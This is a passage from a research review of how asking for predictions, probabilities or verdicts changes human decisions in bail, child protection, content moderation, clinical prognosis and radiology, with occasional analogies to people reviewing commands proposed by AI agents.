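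Making the rule's decision final would avoid this, but the rule may be worse than the person it replaces. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula converted risk scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, with or without seeing the recommendation. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve how well the judge's decisions matched defendants' behaviour. Always following the formula would have produced more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mainly because the formula recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

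A higher cut-off might have fixed some of that harshness. The formula also used an algorithm's scores, not human forecasts, and the trial covered only one judge. Still, the result shows that taking the value judgement away from the reviewer doesn't guarantee a better one. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but tentative signs that the scores led to stricter decisions for men rated as risky. That would fit Green and Chen's bail result.

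### Experts who used risk scores without following them

Paying attention to risk doesn't always make people neglect other considerations. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with child-protection workers in Colorado, who meet in teams of about five to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the authorities were to remove each child from home within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among these children than in the control group.

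The teams seem to have achieved this by using other information better. They didn't do it by investigating more families or concentrating on high scores. When a score was available, workers mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes and paid more attention to what had changed since earlier reports. The score summarised a family's history, which probably freed workers to think about the new allegation. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the effect on a combined index of harm was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and the difference in mentions of family structure fell just short of significance.

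Grimon and Mills also asked whether a compulsory threshold would have done better. When workers could not see the score, children the algorithm rated 20 but workers chose not to investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Forcing an investigation might have protected some of them. When workers could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so a compulsory rule would have added little. Investigating only the 30% of children with the highest scores would probably have done no better than the teams did with the tool, and would have meant more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

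These results are a stronger argument against applying a threshold to that algorithm's score than against applying one to a person's forecast. The score was calculated without any information about the current allegation, which a worker asked to predict harm would have considered. A child whose family has no record could have a low score even when a clear report of sexual abuse legally requires an investigation.

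Workers in the trial, though, appear to have considered both how much danger a child was in and how much an investigation would help. The threshold formula assumes that rejecting a harmful action prevents the harm. That is reasonable for a command that deletes files, because it does nothing if it never runs, but an investigation may not make a family any safer. Reviewers who can also warn the user or restart the agent would have to predict what each option would achieve.

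College admissions officers seem to have been harder to influence. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 on how likely a selective American university was to admit them. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

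The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points. Because only about 4% of these applicants got in, an increase that large would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one made officers care more about what it measured.

Letting experts depart from a score doesn't always help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. An organisation might let such people depart from the threshold and hold everyone else to it, but to identify them it would need a record of reviewers' past decisions and the outcomes.

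Few of these studies can show whether people would let risk outweigh other values more or less after working with risk estimates for months. Green and Chen's participants, for example, spent an average of 19 minutes on the experiment. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the advice. According to *Man and machine*, the influence of risk scores on judges' sentences in Virginia faded over time.

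## Content moderation: asking what is there or whether a rule is broken

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform allows. A platform can ask moderators whether a post breaks its rules, or ask only what the post contains and let a computer apply the rules. The second method resembles the separate threshold for bail, because a fixed rule turns people's assessments into decisions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared the two methods and found more violations when people answered factual questions than when they judged whether a rule was broken.

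The researchers invented four sets of rules. Each listed three features, any one of which was enough for a violation.

| Rules for | Features that count as a violation | Extra violations from factual questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
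| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 |

For each set of rules, the researchers chose 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each item in each condition. One group said whether each of the three features was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers then applied the rule to their answers. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

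The two groups differed more on individual items than the averages suggest. Their answers were significantly different on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. With 20 people per group, a gap on one item has to be about 35 percentage points to be significant when opinion is evenly divided, so many real differences go undetected. But up to 5% of items can also appear significant by chance, so chance alone could account for the 3.5% for comments. The shift for comments is clear only in the average over all 2,000. Since comments are the closest of the four kinds of item to real content moderation, the effect in real moderation may be modest.

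The gap was wider on items the researchers defined as contested, where at least a fifth of the people answering factual questions disagreed with the rest. Among contested meals, 63% got significantly different answers.

### One dog, two questions

Suppose twenty people answer the factual questions about a photo of a stocky dog with some mud on its coat. (The numbers here are invented, but the gap is typical of the dog photos.) Ten say the dog is large, and four say it isn't well groomed, two of whom also called it large. Nobody says it looks aggressive. In total, 12 people reported at least one feature, so the computer records a violation for 60% of the group.

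Another 20 people read the building's pet code and say whether the dog breaks it. Eight of them (40%) say yes. If the building bans any dog that most people find in violation, the dog has to leave under the first method but can stay under the second.

The same person could give both answers without seeing the dog any differently. If they think it 60% likely that a dog of this size counts as large, they would say yes to "Is it large?" because that is the more likely answer. But when asked whether the dog breaks the code, they also consider how a wrongful ban would affect the owner. If wrongly banning a dog is twice as bad as wrongly allowing one, they would need to be at least 67% sure that it is large, so they would say no. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that people worry more about wrongly finding a violation when somebody could suffer for it, but they didn't test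 it.

The people who answered factual questions may also have reported more violations because three questions gave them three chances to trigger the rule by accident, while the people who judged the rule gave only one verdict. If 5% of people wrongly tick each feature, and their errors are independent, about 14% will report a violation where there is none. The rule group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests that the number of questions isn't the whole cause. However, someone who has just said "no violation" has little reason to then tick "large". In a check on part of the data, the researchers asked the rule group about the features before the violation, and the verdicts did not change significantly. Having reviewers list the facts before they decide may therefore make little difference if they already know what the facts will be used for.

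Factual answers still differed significantly from rule judgments in all four settings when people were given context. The researchers tested this because the people who judged the rule might have known more about the situation, and bare skin that looks like a lot for an office may look ordinary on a night out. A third condition therefore asked the same factual questions with a sentence of context, for example that the aim was to identify dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". For meals and dogs, which had the largest gaps, the context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it raised the share of items that differed significantly from the rule judgments from about 4% to 10%.

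This largely rules out missing context as the explanation. It doesn't show which part of judging a rule makes people more lenient, because people in the third condition still didn't know that one "yes" would be enough for a violation. Assignment to groups also wasn't strictly random, because the researchers released the work for each condition in successive batches and barred people from doing more than one condition. The gap remained when they controlled for age and gender, which they had for some participants.

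### Which group was wrong?

This experiment can't show whether either question made people more accurate, because it had no independently established correct answers. Measuring the dog wouldn't provide one, since the code doesn't specify how large is too large. Without a correct answer for each item, researchers can't calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates or sensitivity. The experiment does show that one question made people stricter than the other, which is a shift in criterion.

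Balagopalan and colleagues also trained AI models on the two sets of answers and report that the models trained on factual answers were less accurate. Accuracy fell about as much as it would if 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted. But they scored every model against the verdicts of people who had judged whether the rule was broken, which assumes that those people were right. They justify this standard by saying that a platform that automates moderation wants to reproduce human verdicts, but a platform that thought its moderators too lenient would choose a different one.

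The leniency is arguably a bias because the rule leaves no room for it. The pet code makes size alone a violation, so a dog that counts as large when nothing is at stake should still count as large when its owner might have to move. Moderators who give the benefit of the doubt without saying so can also give it more readily to people they like. The researchers doubt that prejudice explains their result, because the gap was large for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a protected group is unlikely to matter. In a preliminary check, models trained on the two kinds of answer differed in how many violations they predicted by 13.5 points for comments that mention men and 14.6 points for comments that mention women. The similar gaps give little sign of favouritism towards men or women, though the check did not cover other kinds of group.

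The leniency could also be legitimate discretion. "Large" is vague, and whoever wrote the code presumably wanted to keep out dogs that don't suit an apartment, not every dog that someone might call large. A person who judges whether the rule is broken can consider its purpose and reasonably require more certainty before imposing a penalty. Courts usually allow similar discretion, since juries return a verdict without first reporting which facts they accept. On this view, asking factual questions makes the system harsher than anyone intended.

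Which view is more convincing depends on how much harm each type of error would do. Giving the benefit of the doubt makes sense for a muddy dog but less sense for a command that might delete a customer database. Reviewers should need less evidence to reject such a command, and a factual question such as "Does this command delete files?" might help by making them stricter.

### Features are not forecasts

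"Is this dog large?" is a question about the present, while "Will a neighbour complain about this dog within a year?" is a prediction question, which later events can settle. The experiment asked the first kind of question, so it supports only part of the case for prediction questions. It shows that applying a rule to people's answers can produce different decisions from the ones those people would make themselves, but not that those decisions would be better.

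A classic study by Simon and Mahan, which Balagopalan and colleagues describe, is closer to the proposal because it asked for a probability. Jurors who first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to convict. This factual question made people more lenient, whereas the ones about dogs and meals led people to find more violations. Perhaps a juror who has just written "80%" notices that this falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Asking for a probability may therefore make verdicts harsher or more lenient, depending on the threshold people would otherwise have used.

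When outcomes are known, researchers can check whether stricter reviewers are also more accurate. In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022), people estimated the chance that defendants would reoffend within two years, using one of seven versions of the task. Some had to consider the case against their first estimate, others had to spend 15 more seconds on it, and others saw what earlier participants had predicted. The version of the task strongly affected how strict people were, but there was little evidence that it affected their accuracy. All seven groups gave probabilities, so the experiment can't show what happens when reviewers give a probability instead of a verdict. It does suggest that redesigning a review task changes strictness much more easily than accuracy.

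### Predicting what other people would say

Moderators could instead predict other people's judgments, for example by answering "Would most users find this post offensive?" This is a forecast because the platform can check the answer by surveying users. Asking this might also keep moderators' own opinions out of their answers, since someone who finds a joke harmless can still predict that others will object.

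The most encouraging evidence comes from judgments of faces in photos. Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, asked 1,960 online workers how positive or negative a person's expression was. They wanted to estimate how a large group would divide over each photo while paying as few people as possible. Workers gave their own answer in four of the eight versions of the task and predicted other people's answers in the other four. Depending on the version, they picked one label, picked every plausible label, ranked the labels, or spread 100 tokens over them to express probabilities.

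In the most efficient version, workers picked every label they thought others would choose. This matched the accuracy of the usual method, in which each worker picks one label of their own, with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less working time. But thinking about others helped only in this format, not when workers gave probabilities. The probability versions also took longer and weren't the most accurate, because workers put too much probability on too few labels. A moderator with the same habit would often put 0% on harms that deserve 5%, and a rule with a low threshold would miss them.

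*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) applies the idea more broadly than this result supports. People labelled small pictures with percentages and considered how 100 other workers might respond. The paper cites Chung's experiment as evidence that imagining others' responses makes answers more representative, but in that experiment it didn't do so when people gave percentages.

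Chung and colleagues also expect their findings to apply best where people disagree because the material is ambiguous. In political arguments, people often disagree because their values differ, which makes it much harder to predict what others will think. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues showed comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC to about 750 American adults. Participants said how offensive they found each comment, then predicted how offensive people of other political affiliations would find it. Most comments went to about 20 people each, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents.

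The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers match no more often than chance and 1 when they match completely. Democrats and Independents had the most similar opinions, but their kappa was only 0.43. They predicted each other's reactions reasonably well but predicted Republicans' reactions poorly. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' reactions.

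When each pair of groups predicted what would offend the third, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other the most, but their shared predictions about Republicans were often wrong. For comments about abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed on what Democrats would find offensive, but their predictions didn't match what Democrats said. A platform whose moderators were all Democrats and Independents might mistake their agreement for accuracy. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) reports that, in these data, Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own. Asking for predictions can therefore replace varied personal opinions with a shared stereotype.

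Some of the apparent errors may come from the small samples, which make any prediction look less accurate than it is. If 60% of all Republicans find a comment offensive, there is only about a 54% chance that at least four people in a random sample of six will. But small samples don't explain why Republicans were so much harder to predict than the other groups, whose samples were about as small.

The participants also said whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Of the general political comments they found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23%, and Independents 17%. A rule that removed everything people called offensive would take down four to six times as many of these comments as the same people wanted removed. Nobody had told them that offensive comments were against the rules, so this does not repeat the pet-code experiment, but it shows that calling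 a comment offensive can be very different from deciding to remove it.

### Predicting a moderator's decision

A platform could also ask whether an experienced moderator would remove a post, or whether a removal would survive an appeal. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) studied the first question with 798 users of a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The users judged comments from a pool of 1,876 that someone had reported for breaking the forum's rules, and the researchers compared their answers with what the forum's volunteer moderators had done.

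Users' opinions on whether a comment should be removed correlated only loosely with the moderators' decisions, from 0.14 to 0.45 depending on the rule. The correlations were only slightly higher when users predicted what the moderators would do. Disagreement about the rules can't explain much of the weak correlation, since more than 70% of users supported four of the five rules.

If users had known how moderators behave and set their own views aside, their predictions should have matched moderators' decisions much more closely than their opinions did. They may have assumed that moderators think as they do, or they may have had no way of knowing how moderators decide. The correlations fit both explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to know each person's views on the topic and check how strongly these show in the predictions. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced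 Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, proposes a similar comparison between workers' opinions on a topic and the labels they give.

Users also considerably underestimated how many comments the moderators removed. This base-rate error is easier to correct than errors about individual comments. Telling people the removal rate, as Fogliato's participants learned the re-arrest rate, could bring their average prediction closer to the true rate, but it would not help them tell which comments will be removed.

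Professional moderators see far more decisions than ordinary users and would probably predict them better, especially with feedback. None of these experiments tested that, and none asked anyone to predict the result of an appeal. Appeals produce definite answers but have a selective labels problem, because users can appeal only when a moderator has removed their post, and many won't. A moderator who left up a threat would never see a ruling on it. To avoid this, the platform would have to send a random sample of all posts, including those left up, to whoever decides appeals.

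Users don't reliably predict the removal of their own posts either. In a survey that Koshy and colleagues describe, 73% of Reddit users whose post had just been removed said they hadn't suspected it would be. This figure may overstate how badly users in general predict, because people who expect a removal may not post in the first place. Even for the person most affected, predicting a decision is different from agreeing with it. About 60% of the same users called the removal unfair, so at least about 13% hadn't suspected it but didn't call it unfair.

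### What the majority misses

Accurate predictions of other people's judgments reproduce those people's mistakes. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult against a minority that makes up 10 of every 100 users. Nine of those 10 recognise the insult and find the comment offensive, as do 18 of the other 90, so 27% of users object. A moderator asked whether most users would find the comment offensive should answer no, and that answer would be scored as correct.

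The effect is worst for moderators who belong to the minority. Their "yes" would appear in the record if they gave their own opinion, but they have to answer "no" to predict the majority correctly, so the platform loses what they knew that others didn't. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) similarly points out that a labeller whose answers are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but may be right and free of prejudice, for example because the comment is about a community they belong to. The paper cites interviews in which people who build AI systems could not tell minority opinions from careless answers.

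According to *Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, only 0.09% of workers always agreed with the majority on whether sentences were toxic. This is weaker evidence against majority labels than it sounds, because almost nobody would agree every time even if the majority represented nearly everyone well. A person who agrees with the majority 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of doing so on all of 100 sentences. The disagreements would be stronger evidence if they clustered in particular groups.

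Asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no preserves some of the lost information. The moderator could answer "27%", and the platform could review everything above 20%. But a mildly rude comment that annoys a quarter of every group would get about the same number as the insult. To separate them, the platform would have to ask about the people the comment targets, 90% of whom object to the insult. Moderators from outside that group would then be making the kind of prediction that went badly for Republicans in the YouTube study. A statistical model might predict better. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual labellers' ratings and found that their answers to a survey about their online preferences were very useful for doing so, which means a platform may not need to collect as many sensitive details about them.

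Predicting a superior's decisions has the same drawback on a smaller scale. If an appeals panel is too quick to see threats in one group's slang, the moderators who learn to make the same mistake will get the best prediction scores.

### Posts that an AI has flagged

On platforms where AI selects the posts that moderators see, the choice of AI can matter more than the wording of the question, because the wording has no effect on posts that moderators never see. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine classifiers, all much simpler than today's language models, on three million of the YouTube comments. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers, about 17.5% by exactly one, and only 0.03% by all nine. If a platform picked one of the nine at random and showed moderators only what it flagged, a comment flagged by exactly one classifier would have a one-in-nine chance of reaching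 a moderator.

The AI can also influence the answers. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people decided whether social media posts were sponsored, some with the help of explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations increased agreement among the labellers, most among legal experts. But when people labelled posts both with and without explanations, the explanations also moved their answers towards the AI's predictions, by more than the share of sponsored posts would account for. Some of the added agreement may therefore have come from following the same cues, so, as with the Democrats and Independents, it is not by itself evidence of accuracy.

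A moderator who predicts the majority's view may add especially little to an AI's flag. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) points out that a language model is in a sense already an average over many people's writing, and may share the biases of majority labels. If the model misses a coded insult because most people would, a moderator who correctly predicts most people's reaction will miss it too, though one who gives a personal verdict might catch it.

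## Clinicians: prognosis, diagnosis and the wording of the question

Medicine often has correct answers to check people against, which the moderation experiments lacked, because a patient either survives the year or doesn't, whatever the doctor said. This also makes selective labels less of a problem than with bail or blocked commands. In addition, doctors have answered differently worded questions about the same patients.

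### The surprise question

Doctors and nurses often ask themselves, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" If the answer is no, the patient may need palliative care. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) write in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* that clinicians tend to overestimate survival, and that the question is meant to correct for this by asking whether death is possible rather than likely. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes it as a prompt for introspection rather than a request for a specific prediction.

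Researchers have scored it as a forecast anyway, counting "not surprised" as a prediction of death. White, Kupeli and colleagues (2017), in *How accurate is the 'Surprise Question' at identifying patients*, reviewed 25,718 answers and found a pooled accuracy of 75%. Van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues (2022), in *The utility of the surprise question*, found a hit rate ("sensitivity" in medical papers) of 71% and a false-alarm rate (100% minus "specificity") of 26%. Gupta and colleagues found rates of 69% and 31% across 68,829 patients in 56 groups. Those rates correspond to a *d′* of 1.0 to 1.2, at least twice that of the people who forecast re-arrest from short descriptions.

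Results varied widely around the averages. In White and colleagues' review, the AUC ranged from 51%, hardly better than guessing, to 82%. Gupta and colleagues found that the question worked best when deaths were common, the time frame was short and the respondents were experienced.

An accuracy of around 70% isn't impressive by itself. Gupta and colleagues' pooled figures imply that about 23% of the patients died, so predicting that everyone would live would have been right about 77% of the time. The table applies their rates to 1,000 patients. For comparison, the middle row uses the bell-curve model to calculate results for clinicians with the same knowledge who predicted death only when it was more likely than not.

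| | Deaths flagged (of 230) | Survivors flagged (of 770) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise question | 159 | 239 | 69% |
| Forecast of death at a 50% cut-off | 54 | 33 | 79% |
| Predicting that everyone survives | 0 | 0 | 77% |

The surprise question is the least accurate of the three but probably the most useful. Clinicians using it identify 105 more dying patients than with the ordinary forecast, but also produce 206 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a dying patient is at least twice as bad as raising the subject of death too early. The wording seems to have lowered clinicians' threshold for identifying a patient as dying, as its inventors intended.

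A reviewer of AI actions could answer a similar question, such as "Would you be surprised if this command destroyed data?" That would catch more of the rare harmful actions than a yes-or-no forecast, but would cause many false alarms. At Gupta and colleagues' rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 agent actions would catch 14 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly stop about 300 of the 980 harmless ones.

### Surprise and probability side by side

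Doctors differ in what they mean by "surprised". For *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, 250 general practitioners in six European countries read descriptions of up to 20 invented patients. For each patient, they answered the surprise question and estimated the probability of death within a year. On average, they consistently answered "not surprised" once they put the probability above about 50%, but this threshold varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so one might switch at 30% and another at 70%. For 55% of the doctors, no single cut-off fitted all their answers, much like the people who forecast re-arrest.

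An average cut-off of 50% suggests an ordinary forecast, but this doesn't fit well with the pooled results, in which clinicians flagged about 40% of patients and only 23% died. The doctors may have given percentages that were too high, or judged invented patients differently from real ones. The paper suggests standardising the question, for example by defining a surprise as a death with a probability below 50%. Doctors would then agree on what they were being asked, but those who followed the definition would be making the forecast in the middle row of the table, which misses three-quarters of the deaths. A lower figure, such as 20%, would suit the question's purpose better.

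Palliative-care doctors at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai used both kinds of question for 160 real patients with advanced cancers of the liver, pancreas or gallbladder. For each patient, researchers picked three of seven doctors at random to make the estimates. The surprise question appeared to win easily:

| Time frame | Surprise question correct | Probability "correct" | Probabilities of 40–60% | Correct among the other probabilities |
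|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 89.5% | 65.4% | 28.1% | 91% |
| 30 days | 70.6% | 24.2% | 65.4% | 70% |
| 60 days | 75.8% | 56.9% | 36.6% | 90% |
| 90 days | 93.4% | 86.3% | 9.8% | 96% |

However, the researchers counted every probability from 40% to 60% as wrong, whatever happened to the patient. Half of the patients died within 24 days, so "50%" was often the best available answer at 30 days. The surprise question's advantage disappears in the last column, which leaves out answers from 40% to 60%. But that column favors the probabilities, because the answers it leaves out were presumably about the hardest cases, which still count in the surprise question's score. The study therefore doesn't show which question drew more knowledge from the doctors. An AUC for each would have been a fairer test.

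The surprise question's hit and false-alarm rates also varied widely with the time frame. At 7 days, the doctors flagged 47% of the patients who died and 4.5% of those who lived. At 90 days, by which time nearly nine in ten had died, they flagged 98% of those who died and 32% of those who lived.

A single yes or no does discard information, though. *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality* followed 867 people with advanced cancer. One-year survival was 82% among patients whose clinician would have been surprised by their death, and 37% among those whose clinician would not have been surprised. In a study of 379 Dutch cancer patients, included in Gupta and colleagues' review, Ermers and colleagues divided the "not surprised" group by also asking whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient were still alive in a year.

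| Doctor's answers | Patients | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised by death | 191 | 8% |
| Surprised by neither death nor survival | 105 | 40% |
| Not surprised by death, surprised by survival | 83 | 73% |

The AUC calculated from these counts rises from 77% with one question to 82% with both, so the doctors evidently knew more than their first answer conveyed.

A second person's answer can have a similar effect. In *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, the probability of death was 49% when the senior doctor was "not surprised" and 14% when that doctor was surprised. It was 57% when the senior doctor and the trainee were both "not surprised" and 8% when both were surprised. An organisation that finds percentages impractical could therefore get a rough scale from two yes-or-no answers, by asking a second question or adding a second reviewer.

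### Mammograms: a recall or a rating

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer look at a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. This is close to approve/reject review. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists assessed 155 examinations, giving both a recall decision and a rating from 0 to 100.

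The researchers moved the cut-off on each radiologist's ratings until the false-alarm rate matched that of the same radiologist's recall decisions, then compared the two hit rates. Four radiologists did better with the ratings, four with the recall decisions, and one did equally well with both. The average gap in hit rates was 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 6.3).

Asking for a rating therefore made the experts little or no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This matches the re-arrest experiment, where *d′* was the same for both kinds of answer, and extends the finding to experts doing a version of their normal work. However, the interval includes differences of several points, and the researchers selected the examinations to include far more cancers than a clinic would see.

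Ratings can be more useful than recall decisions even when the judgement behind them is no better. In another experiment, eight radiologists read 77 mammographic examinations. One wrongly recalled 4% of the healthy cases and another 50%, but their ratings ranked the cases almost equally well, with AUCs of 91% and 88%. With the ratings, a clinic could choose a cut-off for each radiologist that gave both the same false-alarm rate, which it could not do with the recall decisions alone.

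This works only if ratings are spread out enough. *Binary and non binary detection tasks* argues that they often aren't, because a radiologist who sees an abnormality is usually very confident (above 89%, for example), and one who doesn't see it gives a rating close to zero. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 20% would then change almost no decisions. The same could happen on a permission prompt, where a reviewer who spots a deletion might say "95%" and one who overlooks it might say "1%".

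### Did treatment decisions follow from the probabilities?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected probability estimates and decisions from 227 professional radiologists, using chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

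The average probability was 23%, and the radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up in 31% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues modelled each decision as a threshold applied to the stated probability, plus random noise. They estimated that the median radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of about 33%.

So the decisions can loosely be described as following from the probabilities. But the researchers assumed this relationship in their model rather than testing it, and they used the decisions themselves to infer how bad each kind of error was. They can't show that 33% was the right threshold, or that a radiologist who departed from it was mistaken. The noise could come from carelessness or from something about the patient that the probability left out.

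Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with five specialists and counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. By that standard, 73% of the radiologists' decisions were correct. But if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist may recommend follow-up at a 40% risk, and those recommendations will be marked wrong more often than right. Some of the 27% of decisions counted as errors were probably sensible precautions.

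The experiment mainly tested the effect of showing radiologists an AI's probability for each abnormality. The AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its estimates, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes in reasoning:

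- The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 on a scale where 1 is correct, compared with 0.88 for their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight AI advice.
- They treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes the radiologist suspicious and also raises the AI's estimate, for example, the radiologist counts the shadow twice.

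As a result, the AI's predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. The radiologists were giving explicit probabilities, so prediction questions evidently don't prevent such mistakes. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. However, nobody made decisions without giving probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the mistakes would have been worse without the slider.

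About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) as finding that those with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who would benefit.

### Predicting by evaluating

The proposal assumes that people think about different things when asked for a prediction than when asked for a verdict. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a reason to doubt this in a 1973 paper on the psychology of prediction. Participants read descriptions of first-year college students, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview. One might describe a student as intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hardworking and inquisitive. Some participants evaluated the description by estimating what percentage of the class had descriptions indicating higher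 academic ability. Others predicted the student's year-end grades and class rank.

These questions should get different answers. Someone evaluating a description only has to judge how impressive it is, but someone predicting grades also has to allow for the counsellor's mistakes and for everything that could happen during the year. Suppose that interviews correlate at 0.3 with later grades. A student whose description is one standard deviation above average, better than 84% of the class, should then get a predicted rank only 0.3 standard deviations above average, or better than about 62%. The predictions should therefore be much closer to the middle than the evaluations.

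The predictions were spread about as widely as the evaluations. When the descriptions were lists of five adjectives, the average standard deviation was 25.7 percentile points for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions. With longer reports, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. The only systematic difference was that predictions from the adjectives were somewhat more favourable than the evaluations. Kahneman and Tversky also described a thesis by Ruth Beyth in which people who read about a trainee teacher's practice lesson predicted the teacher's standing five years later about as confidently as they rated the lesson, even when the same people did both.

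Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to people predicting whatever outcome best matches their impression. In another experiment in the paper, psychology graduate students read a sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each one. Although they were asked for a prediction, they answered almost exactly as if they had been asked about resemblance. Their rankings correlated at 0.97 with how closely other people thought he resembled a typical student in each field, and at −0.65 with how many students each field had.

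A reviewer asked "How likely is this to destroy data?" could likewise evaluate how dangerous the command looks and report that as a probability. In the earlier example, with 20 harmful actions in 1,000 and a *d′* of 1.5, an action that looks more suspicious than 84% of the harmless ones has about a 3% chance of being harmful, so a rule that rejects actions above 5% should let it through. But a reviewer who turns the impression straight into a number might say "60%", and the rule would reject it.

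This doesn't refute the proposal, because Kahneman and Tversky's evaluators rated descriptions on a scale, never approved or rejected anybody, and had no stake in the answer. Where people do have a stake, wording can matter, as it did for the students who hoped to win a candy bar and perhaps for those who spared the dogs. Exaggerated predictions can also rank cases correctly, and an organisation with a record of outcomes could correct the exaggeration. But the improvement would then come from the record, which could also be used to correct ratings, from 0 to 100, of how dangerous each command looks.

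### Why clinicians who predict still lose to formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, for outcomes such as success in training or return to prison. In all but one, the formula did at least as well. Prognosis is part of clinicians' job, so this suggests that asking people for a prediction is not enough to make them accurate.

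Later reviews confirmed this but found the advantage was moderate. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly tied. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for formulas in the most rigorous comparisons. Kuncel and colleagues found a wider gap in a 2013 review of hiring. When experts combined information about applicants in their heads, their ratings correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined it.

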